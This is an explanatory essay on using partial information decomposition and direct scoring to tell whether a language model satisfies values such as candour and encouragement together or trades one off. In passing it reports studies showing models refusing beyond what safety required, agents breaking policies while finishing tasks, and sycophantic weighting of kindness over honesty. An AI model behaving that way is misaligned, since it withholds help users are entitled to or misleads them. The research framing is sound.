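# Telling joint satisfaction of values from trade-offs using information decomposition

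## Values, outputs and the four kinds of information

Partial information decomposition (PID) is a method from information theory for dividing up the information that several variables give about another. It separates information that they each give individually, information that only one of them gives, and information that they give only in combination. Neuroscientists, geneticists and machine-learning researchers have used it to study how the parts of a system combine. A language model often has to satisfy several values at once, such as helpfulness and harmlessness, and PID might show whether its output satisfies them together or trades some off for others. No published study appears to have tried this directly, by decomposing the information that written statements of values give about a model's output.

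Suppose a beginner asks a model for comments on a short story that has a hole in its plot. The company behind the service has given the model two value specifications, which are written statements of values it should honour. The candour specification requires the model to point out every serious flaw, and the encouragement specification requires it to leave a beginner wanting to write more. In one possible reply, the model names the hole, explains how to fix it and picks out a line of dialogue worth building on. This is joint satisfaction, in which a single output meets every specified value to the required degree. In another possible reply, the model praises the dialogue but mentions the plot hole so faintly that the writer misses it. This is a trade-off, in which the output meets one value better by meeting another worse. If candour has fallen below the required degree, it is also a sacrifice.

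The obvious way to check whether a reply honours both values is to read it and score it against each specification. Information theory offers a less direct method, which is to collect many replies with and without the specifications and see how the replies depend on them. If the candour specification makes no difference to anything the model writes, it can hardly be what keeps the model candid, though the model may be candid without it.

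Suppose an experimenter tosses two fair coins before each run. If the first lands heads, the experimenter adds the candour specification to the prompt, and if the second lands heads, the encouragement specification. Let V1 and V2 be the results of the two tosses, and let Y record some feature of the reply, such as whether it names the plot hole. V1 and V2 are the sources, the variables that carry information about the target, Y.

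### Entropy and mutual information

Entropy measures uncertainty. For a variable X that takes each value x with probability p(x), it is

H(X) = Σ p(x) log₂ (1/p(x)),

and the base-2 logarithm makes the unit a bit. A fair coin has two outcomes of probability one half, each contributing ½ × log₂ 2, so its entropy is 1 bit. A coin that lands heads nine times in ten is easier to guess and has an entropy of about 0.47 bits. A two-headed coin has none.

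Mutual information is how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another:

I(X;Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|X),

where H(Y|X) is the uncertainty that remains in Y, on average, for someone who knows X. If Y is an accurate written record of a fair coin toss X, the mutual information is 1 bit. If Y is a different coin, tossed separately, it is zero. A careless clerk who writes down the wrong result one time in ten leaves 0.47 bits of uncertainty, so the record carries about 0.53 bits about the toss. The same arithmetic covers the short story. Suppose the model names the plot hole in 90% of runs with the candour specification and in 10% of runs without it. The specification then carries about 0.53 bits about that feature of the reply. A perverse model that named the hole in 10% of runs with the specification and 90% without would give the same 0.53 bits, because mutual information registers dependence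 and ignores its direction.

Like the two-headed coin, a value specification that stays the same in every prompt has zero entropy, so it has zero mutual information with the replies, however strongly it shapes them. The experimenter therefore has to vary the specification.

Conditional mutual information asks the same question of someone who already knows a third variable:

I(X;Y|Z) = H(Y|Z) − H(Y|X,Z).

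If two fair coins are tossed independently and Y records whether they match, the first coin alone gives no information about Y, because a match is equally likely after heads or tails. Once the second coin is known, the first determines Y, so the conditional mutual information between the first coin and Y is 1 bit. Conditioning can also reduce information. If the second coin always matches the first and Y records their shared result, the first coin determines Y on its own but adds nothing once the second is known.

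All three quantities describe a probability distribution over many outputs, so a single reply has no entropy. One can calculate a logarithmic term for one prompt and reply, but its probabilities still come from the whole collection. Averaging also hides differences between individual cases. Williams and Beer (2010) point out in *Nonnegative Decomposition of Multivariate Information* that two sources can give the same average amount of information while informing about different outcomes of the target. A thousand replies may have a high average for both specifications and still include fifty that crush the beginner.

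### Splitting the total into four

Ordinary mutual information can measure what V1 carries about Y, what V2 carries, and what the pair carries. It cannot tell whether the two sources repeat each other. Liardi, Down and colleagues (2026), in *The mathematical landscape of partial information decomposition*, illustrate the gap with letters. An encrypted letter and a second letter explaining how to decrypt it are useless separately and convey the message together. Two copies of the same plain letter convey it twice. Williams and Beer's idea in 2010 was to give each kind of contribution its own term. With two sources there are four parts, which researchers call atoms:

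- redundancy, R: information about the target that each source gives on its own;
- unique information, U1 and U2: information that only V1 gives, and information that only V2 gives;
- synergy, S: information available only from the two sources taken together.

Three equations tie the atoms to quantities that one can compute from the distribution:

I(V1;Y) = R + U1

I(V2;Y) = R + U2

I(V1,V2;Y) = R + U1 + U2 + S

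Subtracting the second equation from the third gives I(V1;Y|V2) = U1 + S. Conditional mutual information therefore does not separate the information about Y that only V1 provides from the information that V1 and V2 provide only together.

The decomposition also depends on which variable is the target, even though mutual information between two variables is symmetric. Williams and Beer give an example in which two sources have a third of a bit of synergy about the target, but the target and one source have no synergy about the other source. Treating the specifications as sources and the reply as the target is a choice, and reversing these roles would pose a different question.

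In some cases the equations are enough to determine all four atoms. Suppose V1 and V2 are identical sources, so that one coin switches both specifications on or off, and the model names the plot hole exactly when they are on. Each source carries 1 bit, and so does the pair. If no atom may be negative, the only solution is R = 1 with everything else zero, which is pure redundancy. Exclusive-or gives pure synergy. Under this rule, Y is 1 when exactly one of two binary sources is 1 (the matching coins with the labels swapped). Suppose the reply ends with a question when exactly one of the two specifications is in the prompt. Neither specification alone helps predict the question, so both single informations are zero, and R, U1 and U2 must be zero. The pair determines Y completely, so Griffith and Koch (2012), in *Quantifying synergistic mutual information*, conclude by elimination that the whole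 bit is synergy.

In most cases, the equations don't determine all four kinds of information. Riedl and Rosas (2026) describe this problem as "three equations and four unknowns" in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*. For example, a model might add a rewritten sample paragraph only when both specifications are in the prompt, which happens in a quarter of runs. Each specification then carries 0.311 bits about whether the paragraph appears, and the pair carries 0.811 bits. If the redundant information R is zero, each specification has 0.311 bits of unique information, and synergy is 0.189 bits. If R is 0.311 bits, neither has any unique information, and synergy is 0.5 bits. Both solutions satisfy all three equations, as does any solution with R between these values. Griffith and Koch, who study the same rule as an AND gate, first bound its synergy between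 0.189 and 0.5 bits, and need a further definition to narrow that range.

So somebody has to choose a definition of one atom, usually redundancy, and the other three follow by subtraction. Even an experimenter who knows every probability exactly has to make this choice, so more data won't remove it. Makkeh, Gutknecht and Wibral (2020), in *Introducing a differentiable measure of pointwise shared information*, credit Williams and Beer with showing that classical information theory cannot determine the decomposition without added assumptions. Williams and Beer proposed their own formula, but Liardi and colleagues count at least 19 approaches since 2010 and report no consensus on which is best.

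### Co-information

One combination of the atoms needs no such choice. Add the equations for the two single sources and subtract the equation for the pair:

I(V1;Y) + I(V2;Y) − I(V1,V2;Y) = (2R + U1 + U2) − (R + U1 + U2 + S) = R − S.

This quantity is co-information, which *Redundancy and synergy in dual decompositions of mutual information gain* (2016) traces to McGill in 1954, who called it interaction information, and Bell in 2003, who called it co-information. Some writers, including Williams and Beer, reverse the sign, so a value that is positive in one paper may be negative in another. Here, a positive value means that redundancy exceeds synergy, and a negative value means the opposite. Negative values were puzzling before 2010 because it is hard to see what "negative information" could be. Williams and Beer's account explains them by treating co-information as the difference between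 redundancy and synergy.

Co-information is redundancy minus synergy, so it can be zero because both are zero or because both are large and equal. Griffith and Koch illustrate the second case with letters and digits, but coins work too. Suppose two sources share a gold coin, and each also has its own silver coin. The target records how the gold coin landed and whether the silver coins match. Either source alone reveals the gold result, which makes 1 bit of redundancy. Both sources are needed to tell whether the silver coins match, which makes 1 bit of synergy. Co-information is therefore 1 − 1 = 0. The two amounts cancel for every state of the target, not just on average.

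The target can instead be two separate bits, one copied from each source. Griffith and Koch treat this as 2 bits of purely unique information, though Williams and Beer's formula gives a different answer. Co-information is again zero.

| Case | I(V1;Y) | I(V2;Y) | I(V1,V2;Y) | R | U1 | U2 | S | Co-information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identical sources | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
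| Exclusive-or | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| Gold and silver coins | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Two separate bits | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The last two rows agree on every classical information quantity in the equations, but as Griffith and Koch decompose them, they have no atom in common. An analyst therefore could not tell them apart from the three mutual informations alone or from co-information alone. If the atoms are nonnegative, a co-information well away from zero still guarantees at least that much redundancy or at least that much synergy, whereas a value near zero reveals very little about either.

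### Longer lists of values

Real lists of values contain many more than two, and the number of atoms in the decomposition grows quickly. With three sources, some atoms are mixtures, such as information available either from V1 alone or from V2 and V3 together. There is one atom for every way of listing groups of sources in which no group contains another. Williams and Beer give the counts as 4 atoms for two sources, 18 for three, 166 for four and 7,579 for five. Six sources give more than 7.8 million. These counts are two less than the Dedekind numbers, a sequence from combinatorics that is very hard to compute. Van Hirtum, De Causmaecker and colleagues needed a supercomputer to calculate the ninth, which has 42 digits (*A computation of D(9) using FPGA Supercomputing*, 2023). The tenth has only been estimated, and *Statistical Estimation of higher Dedekind Numbers* (Fihman, Van Hirtum and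 Plessl, 2026) gives it to four digits. Nobody knows exactly how many atoms a list of ten values would have, or how to interpret each one.

Riedl and Rosas regard the full decomposition as intractable for six or more variables. They suggest computing only the atoms of interest, using a reduced decomposition, combining results from small subsets, or using a summary that gives only the balance between redundancy and synergy. For ten values, working in pairs means 45 decompositions and 180 atoms, which is manageable. But pairs can miss information that three or more values carry only jointly. Suppose three coin flips determine which of three specifications are switched on, and Y records whether the number switched on is odd. No pair of specifications carries any information about Y, but all three together determine it.

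With a third source, the sign of co-information also stops distinguishing synergy from redundancy. Williams and Beer show that the three-source version equals +1 bit both in the odd-number case, which is pure synergy, and when all three sources are copies of the target, which is pure redundancy. Anyone who wants to use PID on a long list of values will probably have to choose a few values, or merge some, before starting.

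### A tempting reading

With two values, the atoms have an attractive interpretation. Suppose each specification on its own makes the model more likely to suggest a remedy for the plot hole. Candour does so because a remedy brings the flaw into the open, and encouragement because it gives the beginner something to do next. Some of the information about the remedy is then redundant, and the two values appear to agree. Or suppose the model suggests a remedy only when both specifications are present. Some of the information is then synergistic, and the model appears to have found a reply that serves both values and that neither would have produced alone. Finally, suppose the tone of the reply depends only on the candour specification. The information about tone is then unique to candour, and the model appears to have sacrificed encouragement for candour.

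Redundancy or synergy would generally indicate that the model satisfied both values, and unique information would indicate that it sacrificed one. Riedl and Rosas suggest something similar to the first idea for groups of language-model agents working on a shared task, linking redundancy with goal alignment among the agents and synergy with complementary roles. Extending this idea from agents to value specifications would need to be tested on cases where the replies themselves already make clear whether the model met both values.

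## What joint satisfaction and trade-off mean, and how they are scored directly

To decide whether a reply honours both values, somebody has to score it on each one and set a pass mark. Suppose a reader marks every reply about the short story from 0 to 10 for candour, and again for encouragement. Write s1(y) and s2(y) for the two scores of reply y, and t1 and t2 for the pass marks. Joint satisfaction means that

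s1(y) ≥ t1 and s2(y) ≥ t2

for the same reply y. With both pass marks at 6, a reply with 8 for candour and 7 for encouragement passes, while a reply with 10 and 5 fails. Where to put the pass marks is a judgement about what each value requires, and no formula supplies it. The scores can come from people, from fixed rules or from a judge model, which is a language model that scores how well an output meets a value.

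Some benchmarks for AI agents already work this way. *ST-WebAgentBench* (2024) tests agents that operate websites, and its "completion under policy" score counts a run only if the agent finishes the task without breaking any policy. *HarmonyGuard* (2025) writes the same score as the average of C × P, where C is 1 if the agent completed the task and P is 1 if it obeyed the policy, so the product is 1 only if it did both.

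Other scores give partial credit. *MDP-GRPO* (2026), a study of training models to follow several constraints at once, reports both kinds. Its "soft" success rate is the average share of constraints each reply meets, and its "hard" success rate is the share of replies that meet all of them. Only the hard rate measures joint satisfaction. If every reply meets four of five constraints, the soft rate is 80% and the hard rate is zero.

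### Averages, alternation, dilution and lip service

A good average can hide a failure within one reply. If a reply to a beginning writer scores 10 for candour and 2 for encouragement, it averages 6, but it may discourage the beginner enough that they stop writing.

Averages over many replies have the same fault. Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024) call it "safety compensation" in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*. In their example, a model gives two replies with harm costs of −10 and 5, where anything up to 0 counts as safe. The average is −2.5, so the model satisfies a limit on average cost even though its second reply is unsafe. In their experiments, they trained the small model Llama3.2-3B with SafeRLHF, which limits average cost. The average fell to −6.92, well inside the limit, but only 76.74% of replies were safe.

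A model can also alternate, serving one value in some replies and the other in the rest. If it is blunt with half the beginners and flatters the other half, it may score respectably on both values overall, even though no beginner received a reply that was both candid and encouraging.

Dilution is a compromise that gives each value something but leaves at least one short of its pass mark. For example, a reply might call the story "nice" and add that the middle could perhaps be clearer, scoring 5 on each value. If both pass marks were 5, the same reply would count as joint satisfaction, so whether a compromise is diluted depends on what the values require.

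Lip service, where a reply names both values but acts on neither, is easier to miss. For example, a reply can promise to be honest while supporting the writer's growth, and then only summarise the plot. A scorer who looks for the right vocabulary will pass this reply, so scoring has to depend on what the reply does, such as whether it identifies the plot hole. The same problem can affect information measures. If the phrase "honest feedback" appears whenever the candour specification is in the prompt, the specification carries a lot of information about the reply's wording but possibly none about its candour.

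### Forced and avoidable trade-offs

Suppose the model could have written any of five replies:

| Reply | Candour | Encouragement | Passes both at 6? | On the Pareto front? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blunt | 9 | 3 | No | Yes |
| Full | 8 | 7 | Yes | Yes |
| Flattering | 2 | 9 | No | Yes |
| Brief | 6 | 6 | Yes | No |
| Vague | 5 | 5 | No | No |

One reply dominates another if it scores at least as high on every value and higher on at least one. The Pareto front is the set of replies that no available reply dominates. Switching from a reply on the front to another available reply can raise the score on one value only by lowering the score on another. The full reply dominates the brief and vague replies, so neither of them is on the front.

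A reply can be on the front without passing both values. The blunt reply is on the front because no other reply is as candid, but it fails on encouragement. The brief reply passes both values but is not on the front, because the model could have given a better reply. Choosing the blunt reply over the full one is a trade-off, since it gains one point of candour and loses four of encouragement. It is also a sacrifice, because encouragement drops below 6. A reply scoring 9 for candour and 6 for encouragement would have been a trade-off without a sacrifice.

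A trade-off is avoidable if the model gives the blunt reply when it could have given the full one, and forced if no available reply passes both values. A beginner who demands a one-word verdict has probably forced a trade-off. "Available" must be defined in each case, because it might mean anything this model could write, or only what it could write within a length limit and with the facts it has. Finding one reply that passes both values proves that the trade-off was avoidable, but many failed attempts to find one do not prove that it was forced.

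*From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025), a paper from OpenAI, treats much of the apparent trade-off between helpfulness and safety in responding to dangerous requests as avoidable. One of its test prompts is a request for the exact current, battery and wiring needed to ignite a pyrotechnic charge from 25 metres. OpenAI's o3, trained either to comply or to refuse, gave the figures. GPT-5 withheld them, pointed to the relevant safety standards and offered to draft a checklist for buying certified equipment.

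The training behind the second answer scores each output for safety and helpfulness, both from 0 to 1, and multiplies the two scores. To isolate its effect, Yuan and colleagues compared two models that differed only in their safety training, using 2,000 prompts related to illicit behaviour. Human reviewers rated 90% of replies safe for the model trained this way, against 87% for the model trained to refuse. The reviewers found the first model more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the second in 30%, with the rest tied. So at least some of the second model's refusals reduced helpfulness without improving safety.

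How much helpfulness a model gives up for safety depends on what counts as help. Yuan and colleagues reward safe alternatives as well as direct answers. A licensed technician who needed the figures might say that GPT-5 had not helped, and by that standard the trade-off may still be unavoidable. Multiplying the two scores also doesn't ensure that each reaches a pass mark. Scores of 1 and 0.5 earn a reward of 0.5, while scores of 0.7 and 0.7 earn only 0.49, even though the second output is the only one that passes if both pass marks are 0.6.

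### Why separate success rates are not enough

Suppose 70% of replies meet the candour specification and 70% meet the encouragement specification. At most 70% can meet both, because every reply that meets both is among the candid ones. The share that meets both is smallest when no reply fails both specifications. In that case, 30% of replies fail only on candour, another 30% fail only on encouragement, and the remaining 40% meet both.

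The same argument works for any two rates. Let p1 and p2 be the shares that meet each value and p12 the share that meets both. The share that meets at least one is p1 + p2 − p12, since adding p1 and p2 counts the joint successes twice. That share cannot exceed 1, so p12 is at least p1 + p2 − 1. It also cannot be negative or exceed either single rate:

max(0, p1 + p2 − 1) ≤ p12 ≤ min(p1, p2).

Without further information these limits cannot be tightened, because some set of replies reaches each of them. Here are four sets with the same two 70% success rates:

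| Both met | Only candour | Only encouragement | Neither | Mutual information between the two results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 30% | 30% | 0% | 0.19 bits |
| 49% | 21% | 21% | 9% | 0 bits |
| 60% | 10% | 10% | 20% | 0.19 bits |
| 70% | 0% | 0% | 30% | 0.88 bits |

In the top row, every failing reply misses exactly one value, as one would expect if the model kept giving up one for the other. The second row is what independence would produce, since 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49. In the bottom row, the model never meets one value without the other. Mutual information doesn't put the rows in order, because it doesn't reflect the direction of the association. It is exactly the same for the model that meets both values in 40% of replies as for the one that meets both in 60%.

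With n values, the lower limit on the share of replies that meet all of them is the sum of the individual success rates minus n − 1, or zero if that is negative. Ten values that each succeed 90% of the time could all be met together in 90% of replies or in none. If the successes were independent, all ten would be met in about 35% of replies. *When Instructions Multiply* (2025) reports that as the number of instructions in a prompt grows, models remain fairly good at following each one, but the share of replies that follow all of them keeps falling.

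The gap appears in agents with only two requirements, completing a task and following policies. *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* (2026), a review, cites results from ST-WebAgentBench in which agents completed 24.3% of tasks but only 15.0% without breaking a policy. Agents therefore broke a policy in more than 38% of the tasks they completed.

A high score on one value can also come from doing very little. In *CRM-Agent-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on business software, the model Nemotron Super 3 120B had the highest rate of respecting prohibitions (95.2%) but ranked 14th of sixteen overall. The benchmark's report cautions that these rates do not establish a causal trade-off between safety and usefulness. Likewise, in the short story example, a warm reply that misses the plot hole reflects a trade-off if the model softened its criticism, but not if it failed to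 detect the hole. Telling these cases apart requires checking what the model writes when nobody has asked it to be encouraging.

### How pushing one value moves the others

The Value Alignment Tax measures how a model's other values change when someone pushes it towards or away from one value, by comparing the model before and after the push. In *Value Alignment Tax*, Chen and Shen (2026) use ten values from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, such as security, power and benevolence, which his theory divides into 56 narrower ones. They built 264 everyday scenes set in 12 countries. For each scene and each narrower value, a language model wrote one action that expresses the value and one that suppresses it, making 29,568 actions in total.

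The model under test judges these actions on a five-point scale. Chen and Shen convert each judgement into a score from −1 to 1 for the relevant value, reversing the sign if the action violates that value. They then steer the model, repeat the questions and record how much each value's score changes in each case. For every pair of values, they calculate the rank correlation between these changes across cases. A value's tax is the square root of the sum of its squared correlations with the other values. A similar sum over the whole table of correlations gives a system-level tax.

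Chen and Shen steered four models by putting two, four or eight example decisions in the prompt. The effect on the target value varied widely, but the system-level tax stayed between 0.09 and 0.15 across their main prompting results. Steering Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite away from hedonism moved the target score by 0.65 to 0.83, with a tax of 0.12 or 0.13. The same steering moved GPT-4o-mini's score by only 0.02 to 0.06, with a tax of 0.13 or 0.14. These differences in tax are small, though Chen and Shen emphasise that similar gains can come with different taxes. They checked their results by resampling the scenes and swapping the correlation measure. They don't report a null model, meaning shuffled or simulated data that would show how large the tax looks when the values are unconnected.

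The squaring matters more for telling joint satisfaction from trade-offs, because it removes the sign. Two values that rise together add as much tax as two that move in opposite directions. Chen and Shen intend this, because they count any unplanned movement as a loss of control. The underlying signed correlations would separate the two patterns but wouldn't show whether any value had reached an acceptable level. Chen and Shen acknowledge that the tax describes a distribution and sets no threshold.

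The individual examples are more revealing. At a free health fair, one model at first offers to guide families to the services and look after their children. After being steered away from power, it waits quietly and leaves the families to manage. It seems to have lost helpfulness along with power, but this conclusion comes from reading the two replies, not from the tax.

### Inferring weights from a choice of words

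Polite speech, such as a comment on a friend's bad cooking, is a natural place to look for trade-offs. *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models* (Murthy, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) borrows a mathematical model of polite speech that Yoon and colleagues had fitted to human answers in 2020. In each scene, someone has privately rated a cake, poem or presentation from one to five stars and must choose what to say about it. The eight options are four descriptions and their negations, such as "not amazing".

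The model gives every possible remark u a total utility:

U(u) = w_inf × U_inf(u) + w_soc × U_soc(u) + w_pre × U_pre(u).

U_inf is the logarithm of the probability that a listener infers the true rating, and U_soc is the number of stars the listener expects after hearing the remark. U_pre measures how well the remark conveys the balance of honesty and kindness that the speaker wants to project. The speaker is more likely to make remarks with higher utility. Murthy and colleagues count a language model's answers and infer the weights that best explain them.

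An example with invented numbers shows how the weights work. Suppose the cake deserves one star. A listener who hears "terrible" gives one star a probability of 80% and expects 1.2 stars on average. A listener who hears "not amazing" gives one star a probability of only 30% and expects 2.2. "Terrible" then scores −0.22 for information and 1.2 for kindness, while "not amazing" scores −1.20 and 2.2. If we ignore the third term and weight the other two equally, "not amazing" is barely ahead, at 0.50 to 0.49. More weight on kindness widens that lead, but slightly more on information puts "terrible" ahead.

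When Yoon and colleagues asked people to be both informative and kind, people tended to make indirect remarks, such as calling a one-star cake "not amazing". Murthy and colleagues take this as evidence that people look for words that serve both goals at once. It could equally be dilution, where the remark serves each goal only partly. A baker who hears "not amazing" might throw the cake away or might enter it in a competition, and anyone setting a pass mark for candour would have to decide which reaction shows that the baker understood.

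When Murthy and colleagues gave language models the same goals, the weights moved in the expected directions but further than in people. By default, models that reason before answering projected a more informative balance than models that don't. When asked to make someone feel good, a model projected kindness strongly but had low weights on actually being kind and actually being informative, which is the pattern Murthy and colleagues had predicted for sycophancy.

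Unlike the Value Alignment Tax, the utilities score a single remark on each value. The weights, however, describe a tendency over many choices, and they let a high score on one value make up for a low score on another. They also depend on a short list of possible remarks. *Comparing human and LLM politeness strategies in free production* (2025) points out that such models have mostly explained choices among a few fixed phrases, while people writing freely use many more strategies. Murthy and colleagues tried to extend the method to open-ended text, but it is still far from handling a page of comments on a short story. One difficulty was getting smaller models to generate alternatives that covered the whole range from bad to good.

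### Setting a target for every value

A developer who wants several values honoured can set a target for each and ask whether a model can reach them all. Wang, Le and colleagues (2025), in *MAP*, do this with reward models, which are programs that score text for qualities such as humour, helpfulness and harmlessness. Their method looks for the smallest change to a model that brings its average reward on every value up to the target. The solution has a simple form. If p0(y|x) is the original model's probability of giving reply y to prompt x, the new probability is proportional to

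p0(y|x) × exp(λ1 r1(x,y) + … + λm rm(x,y)),

where r1 to rm are the rewards and the λs are weights that the targets determine. If the search for the weights does not settle, Wang and colleagues conclude that the targets are out of reach. They also prove that weighted sums of this kind can reach every point on the Pareto front of average rewards.

Their experiments show that aiming at one value can lower another. When they raised only the harmlessness of the small model OPT-1.3B, by choosing among several candidate replies, its average harmlessness rose from 0.25 to 0.97, but its helpfulness fell from −1.47 to −1.86. With moderate targets for humour, helpfulness and harmlessness, all three improved, and helpfulness rose to −1.29. The result depends on how the targets are applied, since retraining the model towards the same three targets improved humour and harmlessness but lowered helpfulness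 to −2.28.

The larger Llama2-7B-chat could meet a more ambitious set of targets, at the 80th percentile of the original model's scores on all three values, but OPT-1.3B could not. The same targets can therefore force a trade-off on one model and not on another, at least on average.

But averages bring back the problem of alternation. If a model has only two possible replies, one scoring 9 and 3 and the other 3 and 9, using each half the time gives an average of 6 on both values. That meets both targets, though neither reply does. Reaching the targets on average therefore does not show that any single reply meets them all. Failing to reach them is stronger evidence, because if every prompt had a reply that met all the targets, the model could always give that reply and meet them on average too. So if the targets are truly out of reach, some prompts have no such reply, although a check based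 on 2,000 sampled replies, like Wang and colleagues', could overlook rare good ones.

Individual replies can be odd even when the averages are fine. One prompt describes giving a homeless man food that had been in the fridge for over a week. Wang and colleagues print a sample reply from the model aligned to all three ambitious targets, in which the man gives the speaker a fist bump and the speaker calls it a kind gesture. The reply doesn't mention whether the food was safe to eat.

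### What an information measure might add

Scoring each reply against pass marks does not show whether the specifications had anything to do with the result. An information measure might help determine this.

Suppose the model names the plot hole in 90% of runs with the candour specification alone and in 60% of runs with both specifications. Those two rates show, without any information theory, that the encouragement specification reduces candour. An information measure could be more useful when nobody knows in advance which features of a reply to score, or when a specification changes replies without changing their average score. For instance, it might detect that the encouragement specification makes some criticisms sharper and others vaguer, which a comparison of averages would miss. Even then, someone would have to read the replies to find out whether the vaguer criticisms were still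 candid.

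## Competing definitions of redundancy

Most of the 19 definitions that Liardi and colleagues compare belong to a few families. Two small cases, both with independent fair bits as sources, show how much these families differ.

The two-bit copy is the earlier case of two separate bits, where Y = (V1,V2). This would happen if the model named the plot hole exactly when it had the candour specification, praised the dialogue exactly when it had the encouragement specification, and Y recorded both features. Each source carries 1 bit about Y, and the pair carries 2. AND is the earlier case of the rewritten paragraph, which the model adds only when it has both specifications. Each source carries 0.311 bits about Y, and the pair carries 0.811.

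Co-information, which is redundancy minus synergy, is 0 bits in the copy and −0.189 bits in AND. Under any definition that keeps the three equations, synergy must therefore equal redundancy in the copy and exceed it by 0.189 bits in AND. These differences give a quick check on the arithmetic below.

### The smaller of two amounts

Williams and Beer's original definition, I_min, starts from the information that a source gives about one particular outcome y of the target, called specific information:

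I(V;Y=y) = Σ p(v|y) log₂ (p(y|v) / p(y)),

where the sum runs over the values v of the source. For each outcome, I_min takes the smaller of the two sources' amounts, and then averages over outcomes:

R = Σ p(y) min{I(V1;Y=y), I(V2;Y=y)}.

The idea is that if both sources give at least half a bit about an outcome, then half a bit is available from either.

In the copy, each of the four outcomes has probability ¼, and learning either source raises the probability of the true outcome to ½. Each source therefore gives 1 bit about every outcome, so R = 1, the unique atoms are zero, and S = 2 − 1 = 1. In AND, each source gives 1 bit about Y = 1 and 0.0817 bits about Y = 0, so R = ¼ × 1 + ¾ × 0.0817 = 0.311. This is all the information either source carries about Y, so the unique atoms are again zero and S = 0.811 − 0.311 = 0.5.

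In the copy example, the two sources are independent and describe different parts of the target, yet I_min treats them as fully redundant. Critics objected to this result immediately and still do. Harder and colleagues argued that I_min compares only how much information the sources provide, not whether they provide the same information.

Minimum mutual information, or MMI, is simpler still:

R = min{I(V1;Y), I(V2;Y)}.

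Barrett proposed the minimum mutual information (MMI) definition of redundancy for Gaussian variables. For these variables, it agrees with I_min and several other definitions if there are two sources and a single target variable. MMI is easy to compute, and Liardi and colleagues count it among the most widely used definitions. In both test cases, it gives the same atoms as I_min.

I_min and MMI can differ when the sources inform about different outcomes. Suppose Y is equally likely to be a, b or c, V1 shows only whether Y is a, and V2 shows only whether Y is c. Each source carries 0.918 bits about Y, so R is 0.918 under MMI. Under I_min, R is only 0.585, because for each outcome at least one source gives only 0.585 bits. The objection about amounts therefore applies even more strongly to MMI. MMI also always sets the unique information of the weaker source to zero, so two value specifications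 could never both have unique information about a reply, whatever the model did.

### Keeping each source's relationship with the target

Bertschinger and colleagues argued that if V1 has unique information about Y, there should be some bet on Y in which a person who sees V1 does better than a person who sees V2. Because what each person can win depends only on how their own source varies with Y, Bertschinger and colleagues concluded that redundancy and unique information should depend only on the joint distributions of (V1,Y) and (V2,Y), not on how the two sources vary together.

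Their measure, called BROJA after its authors' initials, considers every distribution Q that leaves both pairs as they are, and takes the largest co-information among them:

R = max over Q of [I_Q(V1;Y) + I_Q(V2;Y) − I_Q(V1,V2;Y)].

Fixing each source's joint distribution with the target also fixes the information that source alone carries about the target, so the search minimizes the information the two sources carry jointly. Synergy is the original joint information minus this minimum. Griffith and Koch independently arrived at the same decomposition.

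In the copy example, V1 always matches the first entry of Y and V2 always matches the second, so the original distribution is the only one allowed. Its co-information is zero, so R = 0, each source has one bit of unique information, and S = 0.

In AND, both sources must be 1 when Y is 1, but when Y is 0 the pairs do not determine how the values of V1 and V2 are matched. Under Q, V2 can therefore be an exact copy of V1. The joint information then falls to 0.311 bits, which is the information from one source alone and the lowest possible value. So R = 0.311 + 0.311 − 0.311 = 0.311, neither source has unique information, and S = 0.5.

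In this calculation, BROJA's search replaced the real sources, which are separate coin tosses, with identical ones. Liardi and colleagues report complaints that BROJA inflates redundancy in this way and that the decision problem behind it is too restrictive. BROJA also works only for two sources.

*Pointwise Partial Information Decomposition using the Specificity and Ambiguity Lattices* (Finn and Lizier, 2018) adds a counterexample. The triple (V1,V2,Y) is equally likely to be (0,1,1), (1,0,1), (0,2,2) or (2,0,2). One source always reveals Y completely, while the other is 0 and reveals nothing. Each source carries half a bit about Y on average, and the pair carries 1 bit. Since the two sources are never informative at the same time, Finn and Lizier see no redundancy and half a bit of unique information from each. Under BROJA, I_min and MMI, half a bit is redundant and the other half is synergistic,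 because V1 and V2 have the same joint distribution with Y. A model that follows one specification in some replies and the other in the rest could produce a similar pattern, so the counterexample is directly relevant to finding trade-offs.

### One case at a time

Pointwise definitions avoid this problem by working out redundancy for each individual case before averaging. The information that a value v gives about the outcome y that actually occurred is

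i(v;y) = log₂ (p(y|v) / p(y)).

It is positive if v made the true outcome more likely and negative if v made it less likely. Researchers call the negative kind misinformation, though it involves no intent to mislead.

Ince's measure, common change in surprisal, averages the pointwise co-information, i(v1;y) + i(v2;y) − i(v1,v2;y), over all cases. A case contributes zero unless its co-information has the same sign as all three information terms. The full definition first replaces the distribution with the maximum-entropy distribution that preserves the relationships between each source and the target and among the sources, but this changes nothing for the copy or AND. In the copy, every case gives 1 + 1 − 2 = 0, so R = 0 and each source has 1 bit of unique information. In AND, only the case where both sources are 0 contributes. It gives 0.415 + 0.415 − 0.415 = 0.415 and occurs a quarter of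 the time, so R = 0.104. Each source has 0.208 bits of unique information, and S = 0.292.

Finn and Lizier object that pointwise co-information, like the average version, is redundancy minus synergy. Ince's rule in effect assumes that there is no synergy whenever the signs agree. Their own measure splits pointwise information into two parts that cannot be negative:

i(v;y) = h(v) − h(v|y), with h(v) = −log₂ p(v) and h(v|y) = −log₂ p(v|y).

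The specificity, h(v), is higher when seeing v rules out more possibilities. The ambiguity, h(v|y), is higher when v is less likely to accompany the true outcome. Under this definition, redundancy is the smaller of the two specificities minus the smaller of the two ambiguities, averaged over cases.

In the copy, every specificity is 1 and every ambiguity is 0, so R = 1, with no unique information and S = 1. In AND, the specificities are also 1. The smaller ambiguity is 0.585 in the three cases where Y is 0, which leaves 0.415 bits, and 0 when Y is 1, which leaves 1 bit. Averaging over the four cases gives R = (3 × 0.415 + 1) / 4 = 0.561. This is more than the 0.311 bits that either source carries, so each source has −0.25 bits of unique information, and S = 0.75.

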